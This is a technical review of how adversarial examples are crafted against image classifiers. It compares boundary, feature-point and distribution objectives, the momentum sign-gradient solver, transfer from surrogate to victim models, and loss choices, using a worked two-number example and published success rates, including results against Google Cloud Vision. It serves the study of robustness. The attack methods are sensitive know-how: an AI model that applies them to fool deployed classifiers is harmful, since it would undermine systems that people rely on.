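# Decision-boundary, feature-point and distribution-based objectives for crafting adversarial examples

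## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels one a bagel and the other a piano. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the early known cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that gradient optimisation could produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

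Attackers use optimisation to find the change to the input. They choose an objective, or loss, that measures how far the input is from having the desired effect, then adjust the input to reduce that loss. They can base the loss on the classifier's final output, on the internal features of one target image, or on the features typical of a whole target class.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 of them. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it using weights learned in training, then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The outputs of an internal layer, called its activations, are the image's features at that layer.

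The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

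A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For example, the model might classify inputs on one side as "bagel" and inputs on the other as "piano". The boundary depends on the whole network, from pixels to final scores. An internal layer produces features, not labels, so it has no boundary until later layers turn those features into class scores. Attacking internal features therefore differs from attacking the output, even if both attacks aim for the same wrong label.

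### One problem, three kinds of loss

Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. Most of the attacks that researchers compare in this field solve

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Every pixel value must also stay within the valid range for an image. Many papers write the problem as a maximisation, because an attacker who wants any wrong answer can increase the loss that the model's developers minimised in training. Minimising the negative of that loss is equivalent.

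Some attacks, including a well-known one by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, add the size of $\delta$ to the loss as a penalty instead of setting a hard limit on it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) left these attacks out of their comparisons in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* because a penalty cannot guarantee that the change stays under a fixed size.

The three families differ mainly in $L$. A boundary objective depends only on the classifier's output, and it falls as the image moves towards or into another class's region. The attacker needs only the target class's label, not an image from that class.

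A feature-point objective measures how far the image's features are from those of one chosen picture, such as a photograph of a plane. The attacker hopes that an image with plane-like features will get the label "plane".

A distribution objective measures how well the image's features fit the target class as a whole. The attacker needs many examples, and usually some extra training, to learn what is typical of the class.

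### The solver, step by step

Having chosen a loss, the attacker still has to find $\delta$. Dong and colleagues supplied the method that many later papers adopted, and with it they won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. It starts from the original image with a running total $g$ set to zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Pass the current image through the model, compute the loss, and work backwards through the layers to get the gradient. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose.
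2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that a step with an unusually steep loss does not swamp the others. Add the result to $\mu$ times the running total. This is the momentum, and $\mu$ is the decay factor.
3. Look only at the sign of the running total at each pixel value, and move that value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip the result, which means pulling back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the valid range.

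In symbols, for a loss to be minimised,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

Momentum can keep one contrary gradient from reversing the movement of a pixel value. Suppose that the scaled gradient at one pixel value is 3, −1 and 2 millionths over three steps, and that each step moves the value by 1.6 brightness levels. Without momentum, the value goes down, up and down again, ending 1.6 levels from where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4 millionths. All are positive, so the value goes down every time and ends 4.8 levels from where it began.

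This steadiness matters when the attacker tries the image on a different model. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, an image classifier, and tried the results on the related Inception-v4. A single large step fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of images. Ten small steps without momentum fooled it on only 22.8%, although they fooled Inception-v3 every time. Ten steps with momentum also fooled Inception-v3 every time, and fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8% of images. Dong and colleagues explain that repeated steps without momentum overfit to the one model that supplied the gradients.

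The four steps are the same whichever loss the attacker chooses. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues) keeps the momentum and the sign step but replaces the classification loss with the distance to one target image's features. The only other change is that the gradient starts from an internal layer instead of the output. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also uses gradient descent with momentum, for a distribution objective. So in principle a researcher can keep the solver fixed and change only the loss, as a fair comparison of the three families requires.

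Such a comparison can mislead if it stops the attacks after too few steps. Ten steps are usual for untargeted attacks, but Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted attacks need many more before their success rates level off. Examples crafted on the classifier ResNet-50 with one boundary attack made another classifier, DenseNet-121, predict the chosen class 26.9% of the time after 20 steps and 42.6% after 300. If two losses converge at different speeds, a test that stops at 20 steps partly measures how fast they converge. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, accordingly give untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted ones 300.

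### How large the budget is

The usual budget in targeted transfer studies is $\epsilon = 16/255$. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value in the image change at once by up to 16 levels, about 6% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Ten steps of 1.6 levels total exactly 16, so the change never has to be clipped to stay within the budget, but over 300 steps it is clipped constantly.

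The perturbation budget of 16/255 dates back at least to the 2017 contest, where the organisers set budgets between 4 and 16 levels. The untargeted experiments in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still use it, with ten steps and a decay factor of 1.0, on 1,000 images from that contest.

A budget of 16/255 is generous by the standards of neighbouring research. RobustBench, a public benchmark for defended models, allows 4/255 on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of these studies, and 8/255 on the small images of CIFAR-10, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The difference matters because Dong and colleagues found that success on an unseen model grew roughly in line with the budget, so a success rate measured at 16/255 should not be taken as a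 forecast of the rate at 4/255.

The solver produces fractional brightness values, which an image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every adversarial example as an ordinary PNG or JPG before testing it, because some studies have tested images that no one could send as a file.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can therefore compute its gradients directly. According to NIST, the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. It is poorly suited to comparing objectives, though, because iterated attacks on an undefended model succeed nearly every time, which leaves little room for one loss to outperform another.

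In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then tries the finished image on a victim model whose gradients they cannot access. Papers usually call this a "black-box" attack, although in most published tests the attacker knows more than that label suggests. In their work on feature distributions, for example, Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the victim was trained on ImageNet, and they use surrogates trained on the same data. In some experiments in a follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the same group dropped that assumption and used surrogates and victims with different training data and different lists of classes.

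Other black-box attackers query the victim and use its replies. A score-based attack uses the victim's logits or probabilities, while a decision-based attack uses only its predicted labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) defined the latter term by what the attacker can observe, not by whether the objective uses the decision boundary, although the paper's own method is called the Boundary Attack. This method needs no gradient or surrogate. It starts from an image that the victim already misclassifies and takes random steps along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original image, keeping a step only if the victim's answer is still wrong.

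A boundary objective, by contrast, is a choice of loss. It specifies what the attack optimises, while "decision-based" describes the attacker's access to the victim. An attacker who uses a boundary objective in a transfer attack needs the surrogate's outputs and gradients, and may not query the victim at all before the final attempt.

### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. For an image of a bagel, the answer "doughnut" would count as a success for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted attack aiming for "piano".

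The error rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies, and the targeted success rate is the share that it assigns to the chosen class. In their work on feature-space perturbations, Inkawhich and colleagues compute both rates only over images that the surrogate and victim both classified correctly before the attack, because otherwise the rates would include mistakes that the victim was already making. They also report two transfer rates, calculated only over the examples that succeeded against the surrogate.

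In a hypothetical targeted attack on 1,000 such images, with 1,000 possible classes, the surrogate mislabels 990 images and gives 980 of those the attacker's chosen label. The victim mislabels 480 and gives 15 of those the chosen label.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 480 wrong labels from 1,000 images | 48% |
| Targeted success rate | 15 chosen labels from 1,000 images | 1.5% |
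| Untargeted transfer rate | 478 wrong labels from the 990 that fooled the surrogate | 48.3% |
| Targeted transfer rate | 15 chosen labels from the 980 that reached the target on the surrogate | 1.5% |

The attack looks strong by error rate but nearly useless by targeted success rate, because few of the victim model's errors are the chosen class. It still does better than chance. If the 480 errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, we would expect about one hit on the chosen class in every two such experiments.

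The targeted success and transfer rates agree in this example, but they can differ. If an attack reaches its target on the surrogate for only 200 of the 1,000 images, and 100 of those transfer, its targeted transfer rate is 50% while its targeted success rate is 10%. The targeted success rate is the fairer measure for an attacker who cannot discard the failures.

The invented counts are close to real ones. In the feature-distribution experiments of Inkawhich and colleagues, a boundary attack with momentum, computed on DenseNet-121 and tested on the classifier VGG19, had an error rate of 48.6% and a targeted success rate of 1.4%. In their follow-up, the same kind of attack, transferred from ResNet-50 to the compact model MobileNetv2, had rates of 54.9% and 0.1%. More surrogates and a bigger budget have limited benefit. When Dong and colleagues attacked six models at once with a budget of 48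 levels, three times the usual, they reached the chosen class 99.5% of the time on those six models and 17.6% of the time on a held-out Inception-v3. Their success rate stayed below 1% against held-out models hardened by training on adversarial examples.

Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels for an image, with confidence scores. They sent it 100 adversarial images. With a standard boundary loss, the correct label disappeared from the list for 51% of the images, and the target label appeared for 7%. This targeted test was looser than most, because the target label counted anywhere in the list.

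The choice of target class also affects the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues varied the target from the class ranked second for the original image down to the class ranked last, the success rate of that same loss fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. Targeted success rates are therefore comparable only between studies that choose targets in the same way. Most studies either draw them at random or use the ones supplied with the contest images.

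## The three objectives on one small example

The three objectives can move the same image to different places, even with the same budget. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor transfer of targeted attacks to their reliance on class boundaries, which change from one model to another. It argues that an attack transfers better if it makes the image resemble the target class as a whole. A two-dimensional example shows how that could happen, but its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence about real networks.

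### Two models that disagree about a boundary

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which the models use directly as features. The source image, which the attacker wants to change, is at (0, 0), the centre of its own class. The centre of the target class is (4, 0).

The two centres differ only in $a$, so $b$ stands for something incidental, such as an animal's position in a photograph. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* that a cat is still a cat whether it is on the left or right of the picture.

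The surrogate and the victim score an image as follows:

$$s_{\text{surrogate}} = 0.8a + 0.6b, \qquad s_{\text{victim}} = 0.8a - 0.6b.$$

Each model classifies a point as "target" when its score exceeds 1.6. Both give the source a score of 0 and the target centre a score of 3.2, so both label the two centres correctly. Their boundaries are straight lines that cross at (2, 0), halfway between the centres, and tilt in opposite directions. Increasing $b$ raises the surrogate's score and lowers the victim's.

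*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) measures this lean relative to the boundary of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer centre. Here, that boundary is the vertical line $a = 2$, and each model's boundary is tilted about 36.9° from it.

Two accurate models can disagree this much because tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. Likewise, both models in the two-number example can be accurate if most images have a $b$ close to zero.

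The budget limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one. This makes the geometry easier to follow than the usual limit on how much each pixel can change.

### Four attacks with a budget of 2.5

The example is simple enough to solve exactly, without the step-by-step solver.

The boundary objective raises the surrogate's score as far as the budget allows. The score rises fastest in the direction of the surrogate's weights, (0.8, 0.6). That direction has length 1, so the attack multiplies it by the budget and ends at

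$$2.5 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (2,\ 1.5).$$

The surrogate's score there is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5, well above 1.6. The victim's score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.7, so the victim does not output "target". Increasing $b$ raised the surrogate's score by 0.9 and lowered the victim's by the same amount.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a general formula for this effect. If the change is small enough, or the models are linear as they are here, the effect on the victim is the budget times the steepness of the victim's loss times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. In this example the budget is 2.5, the steepness is 1 and the cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so the victim's score rises by 2.5 × 1 × 0.28 = 0.7.

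A feature-point objective ignores both boundaries and reduces the distance to one target image. Suppose that the attacker picks an atypical image at (4, 2). Both models recognise it as a member of the target class, with scores of 4.4 and 2.0. It is about 4.47 away from the source, so the budget covers only part of the journey. The closest the attacker can get is the point 2.5 along the straight line towards it:

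$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{4^2+2^2}} \times (4,\ 2) \approx (2.24,\ 1.12).$$

The surrogate's score is about 2.46 and the victim's about 1.12, so this attack does not transfer either. The attacker copied the target image, including its unusual $b$.

If the attacker instead picks a typical image at (4, 0.5), the same calculation gives an end point of about (2.48, 0.31). The scores are about 2.17 and 1.80, and both models classify the end point as "target".

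The simplest distribution objective targets the class mean, (4, 0). The attack moves the input horizontally to (2.5, 0), leaving $b$ unchanged, and both models give it a score of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0.

| Objective | End point | Surrogate's score | Victim's score | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | (2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 0.70 | Surrogate only |
| Feature point, atypical image (4, 2) | (2.24, 1.12) | 2.46 | 1.12 | Surrogate only |
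| Feature point, typical image (4, 0.5) | (2.48, 0.31) | 2.17 | 1.80 | Both |
| Class mean (4, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | Both |

In this example, the four attacks rank in the opposite order on the victim from their order on the surrogate. An attacker who compared them only on the surrogate would choose the boundary objective, which scores lowest on the victim.

### How the choice of target image matters

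For target images at $(4, h)$, the feature-point attack fools both models with this budget only if $h$ is between about −0.95 and 0.95. With a target image at (4, −2), the attack would fool the victim but not the surrogate, the opposite of the result with (4, 2). The attacker would probably discard the resulting adversarial example after testing it on the surrogate.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists sensitivity to the choice of target image as a weakness of feature-point attacks. In their work on feature-space perturbations, Inkawhich and colleagues collect a small library of images from the target class and choose the one whose features are furthest from the source's. Between (4, 2) and (4, 0.5), this rule would choose (4, 2), the one that fails to transfer. Gao and colleagues criticise the rule for a similar reason. If the source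 image shows a cat on the left, the rule tends to choose a dog on the right, and the attack then tries to match the position as well as the animal.

Averaging reduces this risk. The mean of (4, 2) and (4, −2) is (4, 0), because the incidental parts cancel out. The attacker needs more images, but the result depends less on any one of them.

### What changes with the budget

With a budget of 1.7, the boundary objective is the better choice against the surrogate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest change that reaches a linear boundary, which is a step at right angles to it. From the source, that step is 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96), which has length 1.6. A budget of 1.7 therefore takes the image just past the surrogate's boundary, where the surrogate's score is 1.7 but the victim's is only about 0.48.

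Mean matching with the same budget ends at (1.7, 0), where both models give a score of 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, so it fools neither. Neither model's prediction changes until the point reaches $a = 2$, halfway to the target centre. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) similarly estimates that fooling a model by shifting images from one class mean towards the other takes, on average, about half the distance between the means.

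Each attack reaches each boundary at a budget equal to 1.6 divided by the score it gains per unit of distance. It fools the model at any larger budget.

| Objective | Budget to reach the surrogate's boundary | Budget to reach the victim's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1.60 | 5.71 |
| Feature point, atypical image (4, 2) | 1.63 | 3.58 |
| Feature point, typical image (4, 0.5) | 1.84 | 2.22 |
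| Class mean (4, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

No objective is best at every budget. At budgets between 1.6 and 2, the boundary objective fools the surrogate and mean matching fools neither model. Between 2 and 5.71, mean matching fools both models, while the boundary objective still fools only the surrogate. Above 5.71, both attacks fool both models, but the boundary objective has to move the image farther than the distance of 4 from the source to the target centre.

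### The assumptions behind the result

The example assumes that both models agree on where the target class lies and disagree only on the tilt of the boundary. Under this assumption, mean matching works on linear models if the budget is large enough. Any linear model that labels both centres correctly gives the target centre a higher score than the source centre, so its score rises steadily along the line between them. The image therefore crosses the boundary before it reaches the target centre, and the tilt affects only how soon it crosses. The same argument applies to a single target image that the victim labels correctly, so even the atypical image works with a budget of more than 3.58.

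The boundary objective has no such guarantee. If each boundary leaned by more than 45° instead of 36.9°, the two models' weights would point more than 90° apart. Every step towards the surrogate's boundary would then lower the victim's score, so no budget would be large enough to fool the victim. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) illustrates a case in which the most natural direction for fooling each of two linear classifiers does not fool the other.

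Charles and colleagues also prove a positive result for two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Moving a point at right angles to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes will, with a large enough step, fool every linear classifier that separates the same data. So a direction derived from the data can transfer even when one derived from a single model's boundary does not.

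This example is easier than a real targeted attack because it has only two classes, so any wrong answer is the attacker's target. With more classes, Charles and colleagues note, a direction that is certain to move an image out of its own class may also raise the score of a third class. The victim model could then give a wrong answer other than the target.

Measuring the budget as a straight-line distance, by contrast, does not affect which attacks transfer. If each of the two numbers may instead change by up to 2.5, the boundary attack ends at (2.5, 2.5) and scores 3.5 on the surrogate and 0.5 on the victim. Aiming at the atypical image gives 3.2 and 0.8, aiming at the typical one gives 2.3 and 1.7, and aiming at the class mean gives 2.0 on both.

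The class mean is also a simplified stand-in for a distribution objective. In their work on feature distributions, Inkawhich and colleagues train a small extra classifier to estimate the probability that an image's features belong to the target class. They stress that this objective does not describe the surrogate's exact boundaries. But the extra classifier has its own boundary, and the example does not rule out that this boundary is tilted too.

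### When the victim's class centre has moved

Mean matching can fail if the models disagree about where the target class lies. Suppose that the victim's target centre is at (2.4, −3.2) instead of (4, 0). It is still 4 away from the source, but in a different direction. To rule out tilt as the cause, let the victim's boundary run exactly halfway between the source and this new centre, at right angles to the line joining them. The victim then answers "target" when

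$$0.6a - 0.8b > 2.$$

The attacker still aims for the surrogate's centre, (4, 0), and with a budget of 2.5 again ends at (2.5, 0). The surrogate's score is 2.0, above its threshold of 1.6, so the attack looks just as successful as before. But the victim's score is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, below its threshold of 2, so the attack fails. The other three attacks in the first table also fail, with lower scores.

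The budget is large enough. An attacker who knew the victim's centre could move 2.5 towards it, to (1.5, −2), and score 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5. An attacker aiming for the wrong centre, (4, 0), would need a budget of more than 3.33 to succeed. If the victim's centre were a full quarter turn away, at (0, −4), moving towards (4, 0) would not raise the victim's score at all.

Two models trained on the same images share the class means of the raw pixels, because those means depend only on the data. But each model learns its own hidden-layer features, so a change that brings an image closer to the target class in the surrogate's features may move it in another direction in the victim's. In their work on feature-space perturbations, Inkawhich and colleagues explicitly assume that the target class lies in a similar direction from the source image in both models.

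Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two models rely on different features. They altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic model can separate the digits perfectly with it because it can multiply pixel values together. Small changes fooled each model, but changes that fooled one did not fool the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the same two types of model.

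## Pushing an input across the decision boundary

An attack with a boundary objective can look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, or try to push the input as far past it as a fixed perturbation budget allows. Researchers use the smallest change mainly to measure how close a model's boundary lies to ordinary images. Transfer attacks usually use the whole budget, because an image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary will fail if the victim's boundary is slightly further away.

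### The smallest change that crosses

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, looked for the closest image to the original that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. A label is a poor guide for an optimiser, because a small step usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe how Szegedy and colleagues got round this by minimising a weighted sum of distance and loss:

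$$c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 + L(x').$$

The label never changes if $c$ is too large, and the image changes more than it needs to if $c$ is too small. The method therefore runs a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, for many values of $c$, which is slow. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it took more than 50 seconds for one small CIFAR-10 image. Their method, DeepFool, took 1.1 seconds on the same network and found slightly smaller changes.

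DeepFool is fast because the smallest change has an exact formula when the classifier is linear. Suppose that the label depends on the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so that the boundary is where $f(x) = 0$. A change $r$ takes the image $x_0$ to the boundary if

$$w \cdot r = -f(x_0).$$

Any $r$ is the sum of a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes $r$ longer but adds nothing to $w \cdot r$, so the shortest $r$ has none and must be a multiple of $w$. Writing $r = \lambda w$ gives $\lambda \|w\|^2 = -f(x_0)$, and therefore

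$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\| = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|}.$$

For the surrogate in the two-number example, $f$ is the score minus 1.6, so it equals −1.6 at the source. The weight vector has length 1, and the formula gives the same step as earlier, (1.28, 0.96).

With more than two classes, DeepFool applies the formula to the difference between the current class's score and each other class's score, then moves the input toward the nearest boundary. This may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, the boundary with a class that trails by 3 is 0.5 away if the gap closes by 6 per unit of distance, while the boundary with a class that trails by 2 is 1 away if the gap closes by 2 per unit.

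A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary. This procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change that works. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the image's own length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), compared with 4.7% for a single sign step. The comparison favors DeepFool because it measures straight-line distance, while the sign step limits the largest change to any pixel.

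DeepFool changes an input until it is misclassified as any other class. Carlini and Wagner wanted to choose the wrong class, so they went back to the weighted sum and tested seven losses in it on handwritten digits. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the attack reached a randomly chosen target every time, but the changes were about 25% larger than with the best loss. Three losses that used probabilities in other ways failed on roughly half the targets, yet Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

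One of the three was $0.5 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. At the original image, $p_t$ is close to zero and hardly responds to small changes, so the attack needs a very large weight on the loss to make any progress, about a million on average. Once $p_t$ begins to rise, the loss with this weight far outweighs the penalty on distance. The best loss instead compares the target's logit with the highest of the other logits. With it, Carlini and Wagner reached the target on every image they tried, and on ImageNet they could do so by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value.

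### The strongest push within a budget

A small change $\delta$ to the input alters the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. When the budget limits each pixel value separately to a change of at most $\epsilon$, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently, so the loss falls most if every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. The total fall is then about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Many tiny effects add up, so changing each value by a few brightness levels can be enough to cross the decision boundary.

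The fast gradient sign method takes this step once. Projected gradient descent takes repeated, smaller steps, and is the same as the solver described earlier, but without momentum. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still treats it as the basic transfer attack on which newer ones build.

Repeated steps without momentum overfit to the surrogate. Momentum reduces this overfitting, and newer variants reduce it further. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, an older design without shortcut connections between its layers. Ten steps with momentum fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, while a variant that averages the gradient over several points along the previous direction fooled it on 84.7%.

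### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the random walk described earlier, also looks for the smallest change. An untargeted attack can start from random noise that the victim misclassifies, and a targeted one from any picture that the victim assigns to the target class. Each round then has two parts:

1. Move a short way in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original image, and ask the victim for a label. If the image no longer has a label that counts as success, go back.
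2. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and ask again, keeping the new image only if its label still counts as success.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. On a nearly flat stretch of boundary, about half of the sideways moves should succeed. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curve. The attack has converged when even tiny steps towards the original fail.

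On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's changes were slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it needed far more queries. Per image, DeepFool used about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes through the network, Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much sooner.

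### Cross-entropy, margin and logit losses

Most attacks with a boundary objective use one of three losses. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ for its probability and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{cross-entropy}} &= -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \textstyle\sum_j e^{z_j}, \\
L_{\text{margin}} &= \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\big), \\
L_{\text{logit}} &= -z_t .
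\end{aligned}
$$

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner. Its constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit before the loss becomes constant. With $\kappa = 0$, this happens as soon as the surrogate predicts the target label.

To find the gradient of cross-entropy, take its two terms in turn. The term $-z_t$ has slope −1 with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to every other. The term $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ has slope $e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$ with respect to $z_j$, which is exactly the softmax probability $p_j$. Adding them gives

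$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the third class as the target, the gradient is (0.67, 0.24, −0.91). A step that lowers the loss therefore raises the third logit and lowers the other two, the first most of all.

As the surrogate's confidence in the target, $p_t$, approaches 1, every other probability approaches 0 and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. With only two classes, the gradient's size depends on the target's lead as follows.

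| Target's lead over the other logit | Target's probability | Size of the gradient on the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

In every row of this table, the logit loss has a gradient of −1 with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to all the others. The margin loss has a gradient of −1 with respect to the target's logit and +1 with respect to the largest other logit, until the target's logit exceeds that one by $\kappa$.

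The solver keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying every entry by a millionth leaves the step unchanged. This makes a small gradient less of a problem than it seems, but confidence also changes the gradient's direction. If the target has a logit of 20 and its three rivals have 10, 8 and 0, about 88% of the downward push falls on the first rival and 12% on the second. Cross-entropy then behaves much like the margin loss, mainly pushing down whichever class comes second on the surrogate.

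Rounding also matters because computers usually store these values with about seven significant digits, so a probability of 0.999999998 becomes exactly 1 and the push on the target's logit becomes exactly 0. Carlini and Wagner found this on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that made the logits about a hundred times larger. Cross-entropy attacks failed because their gradients rounded to zero, while attacks on the logits succeeded every time. If the solver adds up gradients without rescaling them, the large ones from the first few steps dominate the total for the rest of the attack.

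In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) averaged the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target class's logit lead grew quickly and then stalled, after which the highest logits all gradually fell together. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing.

### What more steps bring

Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters for transfer. On the contest images, with the usual budget, they compared cross-entropy, the logit loss and the Poincaré-triplet loss, an earlier remedy for vanishing gradients, and kept the rest of the solver the same. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

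| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré-triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

In targeted transfer, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 percentage points after 20 steps and by almost 30 after 300. Earlier studies had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, when the losses look nearly equal. Cross-entropy and the logit loss did equally well on the surrogate, so a white-box test would not have revealed the difference either.

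The gap between the losses depends on how hard the task is. As the target moved from the second-ranked class to the last, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy, but only from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss. With several surrogates, one of which resembled the victim, all three losses reached between 84% and 88% after 100 steps. On Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss put the target among the returned labels for 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy.

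Attacks of this kind need no target images or extra training, and 100 steps took about one second per image on a single graphics processor. In some tests, the logit attack performed about as well as methods that train on target-class images.

The Poincaré-triplet loss, which Maosen Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes how the attack measures distance to the target. It scales the logits to a vector $u$ inside a ball of radius 1, and compares this with a vector $v$ that has almost 1 in the target's position and 0 elsewhere:

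$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

Since $v$ lies almost on the edge of the ball, the second factor in the denominator is close to zero, and distances near the target become very large. The gradient therefore grows where the cross-entropy gradient would shrink. A triplet loss term also pushes the logits away from the original class.

The remedy helped when adversarial examples were crafted on ResNet-50, but not when they were crafted on DenseNet-121. With DenseNet-121 as the source, its success rate against ResNet-50 after 300 steps was 14.7%, compared with 19.4% for cross-entropy and 43.7% for the logit loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies the amplified gradient as a separate problem.

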